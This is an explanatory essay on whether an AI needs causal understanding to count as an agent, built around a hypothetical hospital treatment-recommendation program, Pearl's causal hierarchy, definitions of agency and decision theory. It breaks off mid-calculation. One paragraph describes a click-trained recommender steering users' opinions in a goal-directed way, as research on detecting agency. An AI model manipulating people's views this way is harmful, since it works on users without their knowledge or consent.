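# Causal Reasoning and Pattern Extrapolation: Does an AI Need to Understand Causes to Count as an Agent?

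## What the question asks, with the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence and philosophy, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. People are agents on any account, and researchers now also use the word for programs that write and run code, propose experiments or recommend treatments. Some of these programs choose what to try next by extending patterns in past data. Causal reasoning instead concerns what would happen if somebody changed something, and patterns in past data can be a poor guide to that. This raises the questions of whether a system that only extends patterns is an agent at all, and how its way of looking for a good option compares with the rules of thumb that people use.

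### A program on a hospital ward

Imagine a program that recommends treatments on a hospital ward. For each new patient, it lists the options, uses the ward's records to compute the share of past patients who recovered under each, and recommends the option with the highest share. The program performs search when it lists and compares options before choosing one. It performs pattern extrapolation when it ranks them by past recovery rates, because it extends a regularity without representing what produces it. Its policy is the rule that leads from a patient to a recommendation.

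Suppose the ward has one treatment, which it can give or withhold. Half the patients are mild cases and half are severe. The treatment raises the recovery rate from 0.8 to 0.9 in mild cases and from 0.3 to 0.5 in severe cases. In the records, doctors gave it to only 10% of the mild cases but 90% of the severe ones. For 1,000 patients, this gives the following counts.

| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
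|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| Severe (500) | 450 | 225 | 50 | 15 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

Suppose the program has only the bottom row, because nobody entered severity in the records. In that row, 54% of treated patients and 75% of untreated patients recovered, so the program recommends withholding the treatment from everyone. If the ward follows this advice, 55% of patients recover, compared with 70% if it treated everyone and 64.5% under the doctors' uneven practice. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use the term regret for the gap between a policy's expected result and that of the best possible policy. The program's regret is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15.

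The treatment looks harmful because the patients who got it were sicker to begin with. Finding that a patient received the treatment is evidence about how ill she was; deciding to treat her is not. Statisticians mark the difference with the notation do(X = x), which stands for an intervention, the act of setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

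P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The two lines have the same recovery rates but different weights. Mild cases made up one in ten of the patients the doctors chose to treat, but they would make up one in two if the ward treated everyone.

A causal model is a representation that lets us work out the second line as well as the first. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) builds its models from mechanisms, one for each variable, which determine the variable's value from its causes and some background chance. On the ward, chance determines severity, severity and the doctors' habits determine treatment, and severity, treatment and chance determine recovery. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. For example, treating everyone replaces the doctors' habits with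 the constant "treated".

Following the program's recommendation also changes the data. Once nobody receives the treatment, the untreated patients are no longer mostly mild cases, and their recovery rate falls from 75% to 55%. This is a distributional shift, a change that makes new data differ from the data a system learned from.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels. Association questions are about what tends to go with what, such as what share of past patients who got the treatment recovered (54%). Intervention questions are about what an action would do, such as what share of patients would recover if the ward treated everyone (70%). Counterfactual questions are about a case that is already over, such as whether a severely ill patient who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with the treatment.

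Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* uses a sales example to show the step from association to intervention. Sales data can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but the data alone cannot show what happens if the shop doubles the price, because customers may behave differently at the new price. Counterfactuals, the next layer, differ from interventions partly in timing. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically about the future and counterfactual questions as about events that have already occurred.

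Even a perfect experiment would leave the question about the severely ill patient open. A trial can establish that 30 of 100 severely ill patients would recover untreated and 50 would recover treated, but it can't show both outcomes for the same patient. If the treatment never prevents recovery, the same 30 recover either way and the treatment saves 20 of the other 70, so the chance that it would have saved a patient who didn't recover without it is 20 in 70, or 29%. If the treatment instead prevents recovery in the 30 who would have recovered untreated and cures 50 of the other 70, the trial results would be identical, but that chance would be 71%.

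A full causal model gives the answer as a single number. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a case like the ward, in which a harmful drug looks good. A quarter of their imaginary patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps those patients and harms everyone else, and physicians prescribe it mostly to people with a symptom that only resistant patients have. Survival in the records is 0.74 with the drug and 0.32 without it, but survival would be 0.25 if everyone took the drug and 0.40 if nobody did. The model can also be used to estimate how many of the patients who died without the drug would have lived with it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists the three steps of this calculation as abduction (inferring from what happened what the patients were probably like), action (changing the treatment in the model)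 and prediction (computing the outcome). Patients who died untreated mostly lacked resistance, so the drug would have saved only about 2% of them. Of the untreated patients who lived, about 90% would have died had they taken it. The physicians were choosing well, but anyone who extrapolated the pattern in their records to the whole population would do great damage.

People ask questions at this level in everyday life. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg gives the example of a small child who puts things into the basket on a shopping trip. The child's actions are enough to show that the child intended to help, but to judge whether the child did help, we have to imagine the trip without the child.

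### What observational records leave open

The levels are ordered. Anyone who can answer every counterfactual question can also answer every interventional one, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats observation as the special case of an intervention that changes nothing. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every system of causes, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the level above unanswered, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost every" means that if someone drew a causal model at random, from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability of drawing one in which two levels coincide would be zero. There are exceptions between interventions and counterfactuals, for instance when one variable simply copies another. There are no exceptions between observation and intervention, because for any causal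 model one can construct another with exactly the same observational probabilities and different effects of action.

The ward's table illustrates this. Suppose somebody adds the missing column, so that the program can compare patients of the same severity. It finds that treated patients do better in both the mild and severe groups, and correctly recommends treatment. Now suppose that doctors on a second ward assign treatment by coin toss, and the column records each patient's condition the following day. The treatment leaves 90% of those who receive it in a severe condition, compared with 10% of the others. For each combination of condition and treatment, the recovery rate is the same as on the first ward. The two tables are identical. Yet treating everyone on the second ward gives 54% recovery and treating no one gives 75%, so the comparison within groups that worked on the first ward leads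 to the worse choice here. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two wards, so somebody has to know whether the condition was recorded before or after treatment.

Causal inference starts from knowledge like that last piece, and the theorem does not rule it out. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observational data together with suitable assumptions can often answer interventional questions. On the first ward, it is enough to assume that severity came before treatment and that nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise write, from a statistical perspective, that studying interventions requires assumptions that a purely associational analysis does not need.

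An experiment would also solve the problem. If the doctors on the first ward had tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, the recovery rate in the records would have been 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without, and the same program would have given the right advice. So an extrapolating program can give correct answers about action, depending on how its data were produced. Bareinboim and colleagues accordingly place reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at the level of intervention. They place ordinary learning from collected examples at the level of association.

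Real hospital records are closer to the first ward than to a coin toss. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) derives a limit on how far anyone can separate patients' physiology from the process of care in electronic health records. One of its assumptions, read naturally, is that the same biological mechanism operates at every hospital. That is already an interventional claim, and the observed data do not determine it. A learner can also miss a lot. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a description of fixed length can be enough to answer the observational questions, while the interventional answers need an amount of information that grows with the square of the system's size. The paper offers this as one reason training on prediction alone need not produce competence about interventions. This is a worst-case result for systems built to have the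 property, and it does not show how common such systems are.

### Heuristics and rules

The comparison with people depends on the word "heuristic", which has two meanings. Hertwig and Pachur (2015) trace both in *Heuristics, History of*. In mathematics, operations research and AI, a heuristic is a procedure prescribed for finding a reasonable solution when an exhaustive search would take too long, and it is judged by whether it works. An example is the formula a chess program uses to score a position instead of playing every line to the end. In psychology and biology, a heuristic is a description of how people and other animals actually decide, and it is judged by whether they really use it. An example is take-the-best, in which a person compares two options on the most reliable cue that separates them and ignores the remaining cues. Both kinds of heuristic are shortcuts that leave out some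 information or some options.

The word "heuristic" also does not imply error. Across 19 data sets that Hertwig and Pachur discuss, the take-the-best heuristic predicted more accurately than linear regression when there were only 3 to 10 examples to learn from.

A separate question is whether programmers wrote a rule by hand or a system learned it from data. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use this distinction to identify the software that the EU's AI Act covers. They exclude programs that only execute rules written by people, and they list a chess program with a hand-made scoring formula as an example of excluded software. They also exclude predictors that only report a past average, so the ward program would probably be excluded too. The boundary is not very tidy, because expert systems, which apply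 rules that human specialists supplied, count as AI under the same guidelines, and so do search methods. The ward program is also a mixed case, since a programmer wrote the instruction to pick the highest recovery rate but the rates come from data.

There is evidence against both empirical claims in the phrase "rule-based machine, heuristic human". On the machine side, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examined how language models, which learn from large amounts of text, judge which of two quantities is greater. The study compared candidate explanations by how well they predicted the models' answers and matched the effects of interventions on the models. An explanation based on a collection of learned shortcuts, some about the numbers and some about the units, did better than the alternatives. This result only ranks the explanations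 compared, and the paper allows that shortcuts and exact computation may coexist in one model.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argue in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* that human heuristics are if-then rules, some of which people apply consciously and others without noticing. They also distinguish following a rule from conforming to one. A falling apple conforms to Newton's laws without representing them, whereas someone who gets up when the alarm sounds represents the alarm and what it means. A rule can therefore describe behaviour perfectly without helping to produce it.

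*Intuitive and deliberate decisions* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) tests several descriptions of human choice. Its 128 participants each made 60 choices between two stocks, with four experts' forecasts and past accuracy in view. The researchers fitted competing models to each person's choices, decision times and confidence. A network model that weighs all the evidence in parallel fit best for 59% of people, a rule of adding up the forecasts by weight for 28%, and simpler heuristics such as take-the-best for only 13%. Participants told to deliberate took longer, about 9 seconds against 6, and chose somewhat better, but showed no sign of switching to step-by-step rules. Participants didn't have to search for any of the information, which removes one of the main reasons for taking a shortcut, and a sample of this size could miss a modest shift in strategy. The study still shows that the claim "people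 decide by simple heuristics" can fail a test.

### Three questions that need separate answers

"Does an AI need to understand causes to count as an agent?" combines three questions. The first, about definition, is what something must have to be called an agent. The second, about success, is what a system needs to choose well when conditions change. The third, about mechanism, is how existing systems and people make choices.

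Some stricter definitions require an agent to have a causal model, but that requirement doesn't settle which program a hospital should use. The ward program has no causal model, so it doesn't qualify. It will still reach the best possible recovery rate, 70%, if its records come from patients whose treatment was chosen by coin toss. A rival program with a causal model meets the requirement, but it will do harm if its model wrongly treats the second ward's condition column as describing patients before treatment.

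Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that keeps its regret low across a sufficiently large set of distributional shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. To apply this result to a particular system, we have to show that the system meets that condition, and good results on familiar cases are not enough. A system can also have a causal model without being an agent. For example, a weather simulator can compute the effect of a warmer sea on rainfall without choosing anything.

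Another objection is that good behaviour could come from a lookup table, a stored list with one action for every input. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) answers that to select the best action across a wide range of circumstances, a system must, in effect, carry an internal model of the world and keep using it. That is plausible when the circumstances are too many and too varied to list, but on a ward with two kinds of patient and one treatment, a table with one entry for each kind of patient would be enough.

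## Which definitions of an agent require a grasp of cause and effect

Researchers define "agent" in many ways, and few of the definitions mention causes. Two versions of the ward program help to compare these definitions. The frozen version computed its recovery rates once, from the first ward's 1,000 records without the severity column, and has always recommended withholding the treatment. The re-ranking version starts from the same records but adds each new patient's outcome and recomputes both rates before its next recommendation. The ward follows the advice in both cases.

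Re-ranking doesn't correct the program's mistake. Because the program recommends withholding treatment, every new record comes from an untreated patient. The recovery rate for untreated patients drifts down from 75% towards 55%, while the rate for treated patients stays at 54% because no new cases are added. Barring extraordinarily bad luck, withholding still has the higher recovery rate, and the two programs give identical advice for as long as the ward stays the same.

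The two programs behave differently when conditions change. Suppose a new strain of the disease cuts recovery without treatment to 40% and leaves recovery with treatment at 70%. After about 750 more patients, the re-ranking program's recovery rate for untreated patients falls below 54% and it switches to treatment, while the frozen program continues to withhold it.

### Definitions that depend on an observer

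In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, contrast this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish doesn't explain the path's shape. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

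On this account, the system needs no grasp of cause and effect, though the observer needs one to work out which action would serve the supposed goal. The stance does not help with the frozen program, since "it always withholds" already predicts everything it will do. For the re-ranking program, "it wants patients to recover and trusts its records" is about as short as the rule and gives the same predictions, so the program is close to the thermostat. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of such descriptions as at least good evidence that a system really is an agent.

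Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal together with a policy that usually picks the best action for that goal. The observer averages over many rules to get D, the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and over many goals to get A, its probability if the system is an agent. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

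P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

This is a compression account, because a description that makes the behaviour probable also allows a short summary of it. The researchers tested it on a triangle that they moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculated probability that it was a device was almost 100%. When it went straight to one balloon, the probability that it was an agent was 99.9%. It was still classed as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, it was classed as an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and otherwise as more like a device.

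This calculation requires the observer to plan, by solving for the best route to each balloon, but it doesn't require the system to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go program that maps a board position directly to a move. It can play at a high level without looking ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its long list of numerical weights. So on this account, a system that only reacts to inputs in a fixed way can be a strong case of agency.

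The result is less satisfying for the ward program, whose probability of agency stays at one half however long anyone watches. With one kind of patient record, two options and recovery as the goal, the formulas give n identical recommendations a probability of 1/(n + 1) under either description. Both versions of the program also get the same probability of agency, since they give the same advice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises both problems in general terms. There is nothing to compress in a very simple system, and the account considers only what a system actually does.

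### Feedback, beliefs and outcome models

In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, an agent is a system whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective, as Kenton and colleagues summarise it. On a plain reading, a thermostat qualifies because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures. The re-ranking program also qualifies, because recoveries change its rates. The frozen program doesn't, because it receives no results. Neither the thermostat nor the re-ranking program needs a causal model to qualify, since the room or the ward supplies the feedback.

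Many philosophers instead tie agency to beliefs and desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the example of someone reaching for a cup, whose desire for coffee and belief about what the cup contains cause the movement. They can do so even if the person has never thought about causation. But the person also has to see reaching for the cup as a way to get coffee, which looks much more like a belief about cause and effect. Decision theorists disagree about whether it has to be one.

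Not every philosopher accepts the requirement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe a view on which someone who jumps up to dance when the music starts counts as an agent even without a prior intention to dance. Their own account of AI agents does not require humanlike mental states either. A robot can navigate a room without beliefs about it that resemble a person's.

Neither version of the ward program is an agent on a strict reading of the belief-and-desire account. On a looser reading, an internal state only has to function as a belief, and *Can AI systems have free will?* suggests that AI systems would benefit from such states. The stored rates of 54% and 75% guide the program's advice roughly as beliefs would. But they would be beliefs about which patients recovered in the past, and both the frozen and the re-ranking versions have them.

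Computer scientists often require less. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Both ward programs and a thermostat meet this definition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires more, defining agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates courses of action as it goes, in an environment that nobody has fully specified. Neither ward program qualifies, since each only chooses between two fixed options. But the definition doesn't require a full causal model. It assumes that no complete model of the task captures what the agent's capabilities will do.

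*Math for AI safety* (2026) includes a model of action in its first step towards a mathematical definition. The agent's world model contains a transition rule, T(next state | present state, action), for how the agent's actions affect the world. The bar is the ordinary sign for conditional probability, so the ward's 54% and 75% would fit into the rule unchanged, giving a model of action with the wrong numbers in it. Such a model amounts to a grasp of cause and effect only if using a correlation as if it were an effect is enough.

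Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, explicitly allow for this case. To have what they call "functional agency", a system must generate actions towards an objective, have an outcome model that represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes, so as to maintain or improve its performance. They grade outcome models by Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. They place a large language model at association and a self-driving car at intervention, because the car represents how steering and braking change its position and speed. People can also consider counterfactuals, while a thermostat has no outcome model.

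Functional agency requires an outcome model, but not a causal one, because association counts as the lowest grade of outcome model. The re-ranking program has an associational model and revises it, so it is an agent to a small degree, at least for changes it can detect. The frozen program has the same model but never revises it, so it fails the third condition.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

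Kenton and colleagues offer what they call the first formal causal definition of agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

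Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is in the left-hand one. The mouse can get the cheese either by going where it meant to go or by slipping, so its chances are:

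P(cheese | do(right)) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | do(left)) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should choose right. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the two results swap and the mouse should choose left. They also swap if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time. If both things change at once, the mouse should choose right again.

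An ordinary causal diagram of this example has three nodes, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism node" for each one to represent how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism node for position holds the slip probability, the one for the cheese holds the probability that it is on the right, and the one for the choice holds the mouse's decision rule. If changing the cheese's usual location changes the decision rule, an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism node to the choice's, in the opposite direction to the ordinary arrows.

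Two further checks show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it stops adjusting to where the cheese is. This second check rules out systems whose behaviour varies with the results for some other reason.

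The mouse has to be able to find out about a change to a mechanism. One way is to repeat the trial many times, so that the change lasts long enough for the mouse to learn about it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, is a different kind of intervention, and a mouse that then goes the wrong way is still an agent.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning. A trained policy that no longer learns is not an agent, because it will generally carry on as before when its actions start to have different effects. The training process does count as an agent, because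 it would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects during training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Kenton and colleagues' definition differs most sharply from Orseau and colleagues' compression account over systems that no longer learn. If AlphaGo's policy network has stopped learning, it is clearly an agent under the compression account but generally not under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

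The frozen ward program fails for the same reason as the thermostat. The re-ranking program passes the informal test because it switches to treatment when the new strain makes withholding worse. But it would not adapt if the manufacturer improved the drug so that it cured everyone, because nobody on the ward takes the drug and the program would have no data on the improvement.

The program also fails the check on whether the action matters. If the new strain cuts recovery to 40% with or without treatment, treating patients makes no difference, yet the program still switches to treatment after the same 750 patients, because its old recovery rate for treated patients is still 54%. If recovery were 55% with or without treatment, it would never switch. So the program responds to the general level of recovery even when its advice has no effect. The proof that Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies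 agents correctly assumes that every agent makes the best choice in every situation. This program doesn't, so the proof doesn't cover it, though the check still exposes a real fault.

A modest change to the program would fix it. If the program discarded old records and recommended its lower-ranked option for a random tenth of patients, it would be comparing similar groups. Apart from chance variation, its ranking would then change only when the treatment's effect changed. Kenton and colleagues work through a similar example, a "bandit" algorithm that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward, and their procedure correctly identifies it as an agent. The algorithm learns from the results of its own choices, and it can do so by keeping an average reward for each option.

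### Responding to a cause without representing it

The bandit algorithm shows that a system can respond to causal facts without representing them as causal. Its policy depends on what its actions cause, but it stores only one average per option. These averages estimate effects because of how the algorithm collected them, though nothing in the algorithm marks them as effects rather than correlations.

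MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, treat adaptation as a matter of behaviour and cover the agent's internal representation in a separate result. They use Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A species can grow warmer fur over many generations without any animal representing the link between fur and cold. The re-ranking program adapts through experience. In their view, language models probably belong at the top, because people can teach them things in a prompt. Unlike the frozen program, a language model with fixed weights can still change what it does when a user tells it that circumstances have changed.

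The distinction has practical consequences for recommendation systems. Some researchers worried that a system rewarded for clicks would push users towards extreme views, since users with such views are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build this model from past user data. If people had reacted differently to recommended content, the data would have been different, and so would the predicted clicks and the policy that the system learned. The system can therefore influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way even though it learned only from patterns in past clicks, and looking for an explicit belief about persuasion inside it would not reveal this.

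The definitions give these verdicts on the two ward programs:

| Definition | What it requires of the system | Frozen program | Re-ranking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | An observer predicts it better by treating it as rational | No | Borderline |
| Compression | Goals describe its actual behaviour more briefly than rules do | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cybernetic | Results feed back into its behaviour | No | Yes |
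| Beliefs and desires | Mental states cause its actions | Only on a loose reading | Only on a loose reading |
| Functional agency | An outcome model, and adaptation when outcomes change | No | Yes, to a small degree |
| Adaptive policy (Kenton and colleagues) | Its policy would change if its actions had different effects | No | Yes informally, no on the formal check |

None of these definitions explicitly requires a system to tell effects from correlations. The belief-and-desire account may require it implicitly, depending on what a belief about means and ends has to contain. The formal version of the adaptive-policy definition comes close, because it requires a system to behave as if it could tell effects from correlations. Richens and Everitt's theorem connects such behaviour to an internal causal model, but only for systems that adapt well across a large set of changes.

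### Boundaries, mechanisms and accountability

All of these verdicts assume that we know which system we are judging. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for agency from earlier work: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting in pursuit of it. The paper argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice that the facts don't settle. For example, we can draw the boundary around the ward program alone, or around the program and a technician who updates its rates every January. If we include the technician, the frozen program is part of a system that adapts.

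The other conditions raise similar problems. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A policy that gives different advice for mild and severe patients is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The causal definition has the same problem, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a designer's blueprint determines what thermometer a factory builds and whether its readings are correct. The procedure identifies the blueprint as the decision if the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, but identifies the thermometer as the decision if the modeller leaves the blueprint out.

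Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But velocity also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists can measure it once they have chosen one. Likewise, once somebody has fixed the variables, an experiment can show whether the policy responds to a change, and the observer's opinion doesn't affect the result. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, though they have not yet given a precise mathematical definition of a frame.

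The choice of frame also has limits. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) studies a learning system with two parts: a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor that chooses the action with the highest prediction. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents, neither of which maximises the actual reward, while a coarser diagram contains a single agent that does. The paper shows that the coarser diagram is a valid simplification of the detailed one, in a precise sense that a modeller can check. It also deals with a loophole in definitions based on goals, which make any variable an agent if its goal can be something it is always indifferent to. The paper reserves the term "non-trivial agent" for an agent whose behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

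Another objection is that behaviour can't settle whether a system is an agent, whichever frame one chooses. Kagan and colleagues argue that performance can mislead, since the best poker player may lose because of bad cards and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose a necessary condition on a system's internal workings. Some systems, such as a simple thermostat, only react to the present input. Others have a memory but process inputs by a fixed rule. In a third class, the system's own activity changes the rule, and they hold that only these systems can be agents.

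The frozen program fails this condition, while the re-ranking program plausibly meets it, because its advice affects which records it gets, and those records determine how it later ranks the options. But the condition doesn't test for causal understanding. One of the paper's examples in the third class is a simulated electrical component that adjusts its sensitivity based on its recent activity but doesn't represent cause and effect.

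The poker example also counts less against Kenton and colleagues than against accounts that rely on actual behaviour. A player's skill shows in what she would have done with other cards, which interventions can reveal. Interventions also distinguish the two ward programs, which observation alone cannot do. But they would not distinguish two systems that respond identically to every change while working differently inside. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a related objection to the intentional stance, that predicting behaviour is different from identifying the mechanism behind it. Jørgensen and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, and use rational, goal-directed behaviour as a working notion of agency without claiming that it covers everything philosophers mean by the word.

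The most radical objection is that agency isn't a property of individual systems. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that people attribute agency to one another, and that these attributions are inseparable from holding someone accountable. They describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. A flexible agent can control its behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Others can praise or blame an accountable agent, which also has rights and duties. Of the six definitions from 1990s AI research that they examine, only one includes any element of accountability. They also see a motive for leaving it out, because a company that calls its product an agent can shift blame onto the product when something goes wrong.

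By this standard neither ward program is an agent today. If patients die because the ward withheld a treatment that would have saved them, their families will demand answers from the doctors, the hospital and perhaps the developer. Either program could become an agent without any change to its software if a regulator licensed it to make decisions within set limits and the law specified who had to answer for them. California has done something similar with self-driving cars, and has granted and revoked permission.

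Timaite and Castelle are right that a court cannot decide whom to hold responsible by experimenting on a program. But a licence does not show whether the program would detect that the treatment had stopped working, and the frozen program would not detect this under any licence. Causal understanding plays only a small role in their account, as part of the ability to anticipate how others will react. A hospital that adopted their definition would still have to test separately whether the program's advice follows the effects of the treatment.

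## Whether choosing well requires beliefs about causes

Decision theorists disagree about what someone who reaches for a cup to get coffee has to believe. Some hold that she must believe something about what reaching would cause. Others hold that she only needs to believe that coffee is more likely given that she reaches. The two beliefs usually lead to the same choice, so philosophers have looked for cases where they lead to different ones.

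### The insurance letter

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright received a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. It said that TIAA policyholders live longer on average than people with ordinary commercial insurance, but that it wouldn't be true to say she would live longer if she bought a policy. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) compares this with the experience of French canal builders in Central America, who discovered that spraying oil on the swamps was a good way to stop malaria and that burying contaminated blankets was useless. Both facts held whatever the builders believed or wanted. She concludes that there is an objective difference between effective and ineffective strategies, and asks what kind of fact that difference depends on.

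It can't depend on correlation alone, because policyholders really do live longer. An obvious fix is to compare similar cases, as the ward program could once it had the severity column. In Cartwright's example, smokers exercise more than other people, so they may have less heart disease than nonsmokers overall, but more than nonsmokers both among people who exercise and among people who don't. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

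The repair works only if we know which groups to compare. Berkeley's graduate school was once accused of discrimination because it admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell then compared applicants within each of its 85 departments. In most departments women had about the same chance of admission as men, and in some they had a better one. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Cartwright points out that if the difference had disappeared when the researchers grouped applicants by roller-skating skill, nobody would have accepted this as a defence. We accept the grouping by department because applying to a crowded department causes rejection and, as far as anyone knows, skating well does not.

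She puts this into a formula. A strategy S is effective for a goal G if

Σ P(G | S and K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K)

where K runs over every combination of the other causes of G. On the first ward, with severity as K, the left side is 0.70 and the right side is 0.645, the recovery rate under the doctors' own practice. Every term is an ordinary probability that anyone could estimate from records. The causal knowledge goes into the choice of K, which must include all the other causes and nothing else. In particular, K must leave out anything that the strategy itself brings about.

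Cartwright argues that when an irrelevant grouping reverses a correlation, the resulting correlations can be stable over time and across samples, and can pass any statistical test we would accept elsewhere, so they need not be accidents that would vanish with enough data. The second ward, where the records gave each patient's condition on the day after treatment, supports her point better than the roller skating example does. The correlations there were real, and comparing patients in the same condition still led to the worse choice.

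### Two formulas for the value of an act

Richard Jeffrey took the opposite view in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Arif Ahmed defended it in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). On this view, called evidential decision theory, a rational chooser needs only a probability for each outcome given each act, and a value for each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says Jeffrey left causation out to keep his theory economical. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that we understand probability much better than causation, which Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from the philosophical vocabulary.

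The evidential value of an act A is

EUₑ(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

where O runs over the possible outcomes, U(O) is how much the chooser values each one, and P is her own degree of belief. Causal decision theorists replace the conditional probability with the probability of the outcome if she were to do A. In the notation for interventions, this gives

EU꜀(A) = Σ P(O | do(A)) × U(O)

Brian Skyrms's version of the causal formula averages over the factors the chooser can't influence, and Cartwright notes that her own formula has the same structure.

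The evidential formula works well for everyday choices. Suppose a student is 90% sure of passing an exam if she studies and 20% sure if she doesn't. She values passing after studying at 1, failing after studying at −8, passing without studying at 5 and failing without studying at −2. The expected value of studying is 0.1, and that of not studying is −0.6. She can calculate this without mentioning causes because her conditional probabilities already reflect what studying does.

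The formulas disagree when an act is a sign of something it doesn't affect. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. That was false, but suppose someone believes it. She values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, so smoking and getting cancer is worth −9. She thinks that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. The evidential values are then

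EUₑ(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

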